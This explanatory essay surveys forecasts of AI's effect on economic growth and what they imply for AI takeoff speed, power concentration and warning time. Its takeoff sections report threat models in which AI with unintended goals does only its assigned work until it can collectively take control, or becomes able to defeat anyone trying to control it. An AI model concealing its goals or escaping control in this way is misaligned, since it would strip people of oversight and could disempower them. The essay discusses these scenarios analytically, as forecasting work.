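AI's share of total spending would probably be the next indicator to move. If the share keeps rising as AI gets cheaper, people are finding new uses for it faster than its price is falling, and its growth will add more and more to growth in the whole economy. If use rises sharply but the share levels off, weak links are probably holding growth back. Companies report revenue every quarter, so the difference could be visible several years before it appears in GDP. In the nine-year example above, the industry's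 share of the economy quadruples between the first year and the third, while overall growth rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

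## Why do forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so widely?

Forecasters cannot yet use GDP figures to distinguish explosive growth from modest growth, so they rely on models and judgement. Their estimates of AI's effect range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year or more. The range is this wide partly because most of the low forecasts estimate what AI like that of 2023 or 2024 would add over about ten years, while the highest describe an economy in which AI can do nearly everything. But even experts asked to imagine the same future AI disagree about how much it would speed up growth.

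### From 0.07 points to 30%

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compiled 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. This is a selection.

| Forecaster | Growth from AI, in points a year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | American TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | American productivity and GDP to 2035 |
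| International Monetary Fund | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | American TFP over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | American labour productivity in the ten years after widespread adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Productivity, including faster research |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Output if AI can do every task within 20 years |
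| Epoch AI's GATE model | 30 | World output in the default run |

The figures are less comparable than they look. A gain in TFP attracts investment, so output rises by more than TFP. The last two rows are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them as additions to normal growth. They also come from models with particular assumptions, and the modellers may not think such growth likely. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

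Acemoglu forecasts a gain of 0.71% over a whole decade, while the 18% scenario has growth of 18% in each year, so the yearly figures differ by a factor of about 250. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the difference as 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year gain with a single year of growth in the other scenario.

People at AI companies have given some of the highest figures. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* as suggesting 30% or more. They also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but an economy growing at 23% a year would also double three times in a decade.

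Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Clark called the idea outlandish, but GDP is already more than $30 trillion, so reaching $44 trillion would take growth of only 8–9% a year. If the figure includes inflation, it is even less remarkable, because normal growth and 3% inflation would bring GDP to about $39 trillion.

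### One formula, two answers

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used a result called Hulten's theorem. If the cost of doing a task falls slightly, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Acemoglu therefore multiplied four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the value produced

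Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use different numbers in the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand* (2024). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the two calculations side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
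| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10** |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the two papers, but together these differences make one forecast ten times as large as the other. If the papers had used the same estimates of how many tasks AI could affect and how many would be profitable to automate, their forecasts would have differed by a factor of only 1.6.

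Acemoglu thought even the low figure might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person is hard because the outcome depends on context and may take a long time to judge. Allowing for hard tasks reduced his estimate to less than 0.53% over ten years.

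The distinction has matched later progress fairly well, since by late 2026 AI was much better at proving theorems, which is an easy task by this definition, than at ordinary professional work.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, and if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe, it would add 1.3.

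These forecasts date from 2024, when AI was far weaker. The Stone Center's comparison, updated in November 2026, still uses the original inputs for both, but it lets readers substitute their own and includes a warning that estimates may change as AI research advances. Acemoglu's inputs imply that firms will use AI for 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. Measurements that Korinek and colleagues use imply that the share was about 1.4% in mid-2026, so AI use has not yet exceeded the forecast level, though it could well do so before 2030.

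Hulten's theorem also has a more basic limitation. It is an approximation for small changes in costs, and its formula has no term for new products or faster research. The forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek shows how much faster research can matter. They assume that AI makes office and other cognitive workers 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, which gives an 18% gain spread over ten years. They then add one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation, which continues after the ten years end.

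Forecasters also disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI. Economists at the OECD expect regulation, licensing and legal liability to slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects firms to overcome most obstacles because adopting AI will be profitable. The International Monetary Fund's study estimates that European and national rules could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30% if those rules halve AI's reach in the work they cover.

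### Three scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper, Korinek and colleagues put low, middle and high assumptions about AI into a single economic model. They don't assign probabilities to the resulting scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
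| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

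The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast and the substantial one to Goldman Sachs's. The extreme scenario belongs with the models of explosive growth. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be 2% without AI.

The first three assumptions account for nearly all of the spread in TFP gains, and they matter about equally. From the modest to the extreme scenario, they rise by factors of 2.5, 3 and 2.7, which multiply to 20. The gain therefore depends on how much people use AI and benefit from it, as well as on what AI can do. If AI could affect half of all tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but use and benefits stayed at the modest scenario's levels, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 1.8% instead of 14%.

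GDP rises more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI. Total labour income hardly changes, so almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI and wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because the economy needs more electricians and builders but displaced office workers struggle to move into those jobs.

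The extreme scenario requires AI's share of all work to rise from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, doubling every nine or ten months. Even then, growth of 15% might not last. In this model, AI can do cognitive work but not physical work, and growth is high while AI is taking over the cognitive work. Once it had taken over most of that work, growth would slow unless robots or automated research raised it again.

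Korinek and colleagues leave out most of the feedback between AI and research. In their model, AI's contribution to new ideas raises productivity by well under 1% even in the extreme scenario. They represent rapid AI self-improvement as a larger assumed gain per task. Economists can therefore use the model to translate beliefs about AI into GDP, but not to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The model also gives little early warning, because the scenarios differ little until after 2027.

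Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their own estimates of the main inputs. The median answers lead to roughly the substantial scenario, but respondents disagreed sharply. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this by asking people to forecast growth assuming a particular level of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.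 The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average and superforecasters 12.6%.

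The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall forecast | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

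The typical AI expert and the typical economist gave the same overall forecast for 2030. The two groups look like opposed camps partly because AI researchers who expect 30% growth are more likely to write essays about it than those who expect 2.5%.

Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Even those who assumed the same AI scenario gave different growth rates. Forecasts also varied more within each group of forecasters than between groups.

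This is the best evidence available on the question, but only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. They may not be typical, although the results for economists are adjusted for experience and region. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when measuring how widely forecasts varied, which obscures the forecasts that matter most here. Removing the cap would probably strengthen their conclusion, since forecasts that high mostly assume rapid AI progress. The survey also ended before the mathematical results of 2026, which might have raised the 14%. But these figures imply that even economists who were certain of rapid progress would forecast growth of only about 3.5%.

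I find that 3.5% hard to reconcile with the scenario, because it is a forecast for the late 2040s, nearly twenty years after machines could do most work as cheaply as people. Slow adoption, regulation and weak links could all keep growth low, and respondents mentioned most of these. But they also mentioned the historical average, and they had seen past growth rates in the survey before they answered. Some may have started from 2% and adjusted upwards without working out how much such cheap labour would affect growth.

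The apparent conflict with Cunningham arises partly because studies classify disagreement about AI adoption differently. Karger and colleagues specified what AI could do and let respondents judge how quickly firms would use it, so disagreement about adoption counts as disagreement about economics. Korinek and colleagues instead include adoption among their model's assumptions about AI.

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports evidence of broader agreement about the near future. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public in spring 2026, roughly four in five members of each group thought little would look different by the end of 2030.

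### Paid to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to bring the two sides together in a 2022 tournament, as Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts.

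Participants then read one another's arguments. They had incentives to explain their reasoning clearly and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which should have encouraged them to understand its best arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster had fallen to 2.5% while the median AI expert was still at 25%, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

Perhaps the participants had too many questions to consider any of them properly. The institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a more intensive exercise. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts did not converge either.

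Despite the article's title, neither exercise compared technologists with economists, since superforecasters are generalists. But the results suggest that misunderstanding is not the main reason forecasts differ. The Asterisk article's author, who took the sceptical side in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, blames weak arguments. A growth model that predicts explosive growth with some inputs but not others gives people little reason to change their minds, so they keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience mostly unrelated to AI.

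People with different starting beliefs can reason correctly from the same weak evidence and still disagree, but strong evidence would bring them together. Suppose two people put the chance of explosive growth at 5% and 25%, and both accept that some new fact is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming. By Bayes' rule, they should move to about 10% and 40%, which leaves them far apart. If the fact were a hundred times as likely, they should move to about 84% and 97%.

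The two groups probably differed in how they judged the arguments as well as in their starting beliefs. After an exchange between them, the superforecasters halved their estimate, while the AI experts' median did not change.

### Betting on 15%

In August 2026, several people bet money on whether growth will become explosive, on terms given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Rebounds from a recession therefore do not count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems too.

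The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against them. At these 4-to-1 odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The amounts rise with consumer prices, no money is held in escrow, and Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks.

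EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since joined MacAskill's side of the bet, that Robin Hanson supports Moll's, and that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Hanson can support Moll even though his own study of economic history suggested that a jump to far faster growth would probably begin within a century, because that jump need not come by 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also sides with Moll, but calls the disagreement genuine and important.

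The 20% is the probability at which the bet breaks even, and neither side has to believe it. MacAskill's side should accept the bet if it thinks the probability is above 20%, and Moll's side should accept if it thinks the probability is below 20%. This assumes that money is worth the same to the winners whichever side wins, but $40,000 might matter less in a much richer world. The bet's target is also only half the growth rate that counts as explosive here. The extreme scenario for 2030 would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win, with growth of roughly 16% per person once its figures are converted to ordinary yearly rates.

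Patel has also changed his mind about how fast AI will advance. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, so strong evidence can change the minds of people who are open to it.

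Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Yet he co-wrote one of the main papers arguing that AI could cause explosive growth, so his disagreement with Patel is mostly about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive.

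Moll disagrees with Patel for a different reason. Moll accepts that AI's capabilities are exploding but doubts that the rest of the economy can keep up. Further breakthroughs in mathematics could therefore bring Erdil's view closer to Patel's without changing Moll's. Evidence that firms were quickly handing whole jobs to AI, including physical ones, would be much more relevant to Moll's forecast.

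## What does each answer imply for AI takeoff?

AI takeoff could be fast even if GDP kept growing at about 2% a year, and economic growth could become explosive during a takeoff that lasts ten years or more. How fast AI's abilities rise depends mainly on whether AI research accelerates. The wider economy matters more for how soon AI's new abilities affect most people, how much warning they get, and how many countries have a say in what happens.

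### An analogy and its limits

Economic growth and AI self-improvement follow the same equation. In both, more output supports more research, which raises output further, but the returns to research diminish as ideas get harder to find.

An economy has many sectors, and the slowest can hold back the rest. AI research is a narrow activity at a handful of companies. It has its own bottlenecks, above all compute for experiments, but it can improve even if construction and nursing don't.

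An economy also has consumers, who use up most of what it produces, while an AI company can put a better research tool straight back into research. 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly half of AI chips serve users, but a company that expected an intelligence explosion could move many of those chips to research.

Falling prices also slow economic growth through Baumol's cost disease. But a better training algorithm can speed up the search for the next one even if nobody buys it.

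Finally, AI companies adopt their own tools quickly, whereas computers took decades to noticeably affect GDP growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate all the data they need to automate them.

Because of these differences, a century and a half of steady American growth is poor evidence that AI research cannot accelerate. An acceleration in AI research would also be poor evidence that GDP growth will soon accelerate too.

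### Four combinations

AI research and the wider economy could each accelerate without the other.

| | The economy accelerates | The economy does not accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research accelerates** | Fast takeoff, then rapid growth in robots, factories and output | Fast takeoff while daily life and GDP look normal |
| **AI research does not accelerate** | Slow takeoff over perhaps 5–20 years, driven by more chips and robots | Little or no takeoff, with AI spreading as electricity and computers did |

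Most people who expect a takeoff fall into one of two camps, according to 80,000 Hours. One camp expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting 3–12 months, then an accelerating industrial expansion. Its members tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science. The other camp, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5–20 years.

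Economic growth might stay normal only temporarily during a fast AI takeoff. If AI became far more capable than people in 2028 and robots took another five years to spread, GDP growth would look ordinary for most of those five years and then accelerate.

AI research could be fast even if it does not accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. It argues that we should expect this even without a software feedback loop, and even if AI companies stopped adding compute.

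### Why a slow economy does not imply a slow takeoff

A company can develop a very capable AI system long before it has much effect on output. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value. Impact takeoff is the time it takes for AI to actually do the work. He expected capabilities takeoff to last about three years and impact takeoff about ten.

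AI's impact on the wider economy may lag behind its capabilities because firms need time to reorganise, workers and organisations try to block their own replacement, and people are reluctant to hand over important decisions. AI companies might also prefer to use their best systems to build better ones instead of selling access to them. These obstacles are weaker inside AI research, so Davidson expected AI's impact there to keep up with its capabilities.

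AI research is also too small to show up in GDP. In 2023, Davidson put spending on AI software research at about $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of world output. Spending has risen greatly since, but at that level the field could have become ten times as productive without a visible effect on growth.

The order could reverse if AI systems had goals their developers did not intend. Such systems might do only the work people gave them until they could collectively take control, and AI's impact would then rise much faster than its capabilities. Davidson gave a 15% chance, an estimate he called especially shaky, that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. Automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth that much.

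### Christiano's test

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic output. As AI Impacts records it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

"Slow" is relative here. Output that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, about six times today's rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

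A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what the test requires if AI can fully replace human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The table applies this to two growth rates for AI output. Human output stays at 100, and year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

| Year | Total output if AI output triples every year | Total output if AI output rises tenfold every year |
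|---|---|---|
| −4 | 101 | 100 |
| −3 | 104 | 100 |
| −2 | 111 | 100 |
| −1 | 133 | 101 |
| 0 | 200 | 113 |
| 1 | 400 | 225 |

Takeoff is slow if AI output triples every year. Total output then almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI output instead rises tenfold every year, takeoff is fast, because the economy grows by only about an eighth before it suddenly doubles. The dividing line is roughly a tripling each year.

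AI revenue has grown faster than that. Even at its slower recent pace, Anthropic's revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year. If total AI output kept growing fivefold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only a third of human output, and takeoff would count as fast. But this depends on how fast AI output grows once it is a large part of the economy, and one young company's growth is weak evidence of that.

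### Could the point of no return come before GDP moves?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by GDP. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two might result from different AI abilities and would follow after different delays. He argues that the point of no return could easily come years before GDP accelerates, though he accepts it could also come years after.

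He describes a scenario in which the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It would be too expensive to transform the economy, but it might still be clever enough to defeat anyone who tried to control it. World output could then double over four years before it first doubled in one year, so takeoff would count as slow even though people had lost control near the beginning.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent for power shifting before growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. The conquests took about two centuries, and a different episode might suggest a different order.

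Christiano was not persuaded and replied that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Another reason to expect economic effects first, according to Davidson, is that companies train AI to do valuable work and try to prevent it from taking power.

Christiano's more recent forecast fits Kokotajlo's objection better than it fits Christiano's own test. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. World output has grown at ordinary rates for years, so it would have to nearly double in that final year to complete a four-year doubling by then. If the forecast came true, the danger would almost certainly arrive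 before GDP growth met Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

### Davidson's three years

Davidson's estimate of three years comes from a model he released in January 2023, while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The model assumes that AI becomes more capable as developers train it with more effective compute. His best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them.

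The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson expected it to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year, about three years at twentyfold, and two years at a hundredfold.

Two feedback loops speed up this growth. Impressive AI attracts investment, and AI does part of the research. Davidson thought automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automated research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

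Davidson's three-year estimate is the middle of a wide range. He gave a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 20% chance of one longer than ten years. These odds assumed that the first AI able to do all cognitive tasks would be very hard to train. If training it took a hundred-thousandth as much compute, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at 40%.

The 10,000-fold gap is the weakest input. A human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a small increase in scale could be enough. But computers already do some tasks far better than people and others far worse, so AI might be able to do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson considered gaps from tenfold to a billionfold, according to Astral Codex Ten, which also notes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected a new kind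 of AI to make all such calculations irrelevant.

The dates in Davidson's model soon looked too late. He guessed that investors would start putting large sums into AI around 2034, and in his main scenario AI could do all cognitive work by the early 2040s. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data.

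### What later models changed

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. Its later model differs from Davidson's in two main ways. It uses trends in what AI can do, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate when AI will automate coding. It also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI writes all the code, compute for experiments limits progress, and only better taste gets more out of each experiment.

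The new model also accounts for diminishing returns to software research before full automation. The earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, mistakenly ignored them, so it exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. This correction and other changes pushed the median date for automating coding three to five years later.

Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste were improving. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave AI a 30% chance of going from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three.

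Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasting model by including the time developers need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better algorithms. This is an example of the generation time discussed earlier. The forecasting model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, so it may understate how far a takeoff could continue after software improvements slow down.

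They also began to forecast from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI's help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August and about 20 when AI can replace all the programmers, with the gain above 1 doubling every five months. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in April, while METR had measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but thought that was too low.

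### One company at twice the pace

METR soon produced more direct evidence. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

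Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that result was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

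That is a large change to base mainly on one study. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. When a model gives an observation a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong.

Forethought distinguishes between the initial speed-up, which comes from handing work to AI, and any later acceleration, which requires returns to software research above 1. METR's figure, a doubled pace, is good evidence of a speed-up. A second doubling with the same growth in compute would be much stronger evidence of runaway acceleration.

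Lifland and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because one of their methods assumes no further acceleration. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher still arrives by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's result, gives February 2027.

Other forecasters changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives 20%. They agree that the difference matters less than it seems, because even a 20% chance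 would justify a serious plan.

### Three loops at three speeds

These models focus on software, but AI could also improve itself through better hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops and estimate the chance that each would make AI progress accelerate once AI does all the work in that loop.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
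|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

They expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production, with the earlier loops still running as later ones begin. They estimate a 75% chance that software and chip technology together produce acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together do.

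The slower loops have better odds because their returns are higher. Forethought starts with the historical returns to chip research, about five, and reduces them to three because AI would supply only the thinking, which is about 60% of the research inputs. It doubles the result because better chips also allow smarter AI, then lowers it to about four because ideas are getting harder to find. The returns stay well above 1 even after it reduces them again for the limits of current chip technology.

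For chip production, Forethought relies on the argument from increasing returns. Any improvement in the robots raises the returns above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

The loops could also fail together, since all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research. This is presumably why the chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops succeeds is only 75%, rather than the roughly 83% it would be if they were independent.

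All these figures are rough judgements from March 2025, and they exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. They also give the chance of acceleration assuming full automation has happened.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three outcomes fairly plausible.

- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology are not enough, so acceleration has to wait for robots and factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
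- **Bumpy.** Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then slows. Hardware later starts another acceleration, slowly at first.
- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so hardware takes over before progress slows noticeably.

In the gradual and bumpy outcomes, AI far more capable than people would arrive only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. Few people have planned for either outcome.

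### Who would hold power?

A fast software loop would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so power could end up with one country or even one company.

Acceleration makes a lead more valuable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use an estimate that algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a company six months ahead of a rival has software about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If both companies were improving ten times as fast, the leader's software would be about 240 times as efficient.

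Chip ownership is also becoming more concentrated. In an August interview, the analyst Dylan Patel forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable AI compute within a few years, because they can earn more from each chip and so outbid everyone else (Patel, 2026). If he is right, a software explosion would begin with two companies already far ahead of the rest.

Theft could spread that power quickly. Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and that American companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. The leading company could lose its advantage without the world becoming any safer.

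If acceleration also needed better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence over it. If it needed more chip factories too, power would spread to mining, construction and energy companies in many countries. China and the Gulf states could do well in that case, because they can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. Authoritarian governments might also be able to invest a larger share of output.

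Slower growth would therefore spread power more widely among countries, but it might not give ordinary people more of it. Those who expect a slow takeoff see gradual disempowerment as the main danger, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the work and decisions that institutions depend on.

### Warning time and early harm

In a software explosion, most of the early evidence would be inside AI companies, and outsiders might have only months to respond. An acceleration that depended on new chip factories would give much more notice, because they take years to build and are hard to hide. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, and when people can no longer alter the outcome. A jump in GDP would be a sign of physical change, so a government that waited for one might act too late to alter the outcome.

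Weak links make this problem worse. Jones argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner. The formula from Jones and Tonetti can illustrate the difference for an economy that depends equally on ten tasks, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and nobody can change jobs. If AI made one task infinitely productive, total output would rise by less than 5%, but if an attack destroyed 90% of the output of one task, total output would fall by about 74%.

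Real economies can repair damage and find substitutes, so the loss would probably be smaller and temporary. But an attacker needs AI that is very good at one thing, while explosive growth needs AI that can do nearly everything. So serious harm is possible in all four combinations, including the one with little or no takeoff.

There has already been some warning. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year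 if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

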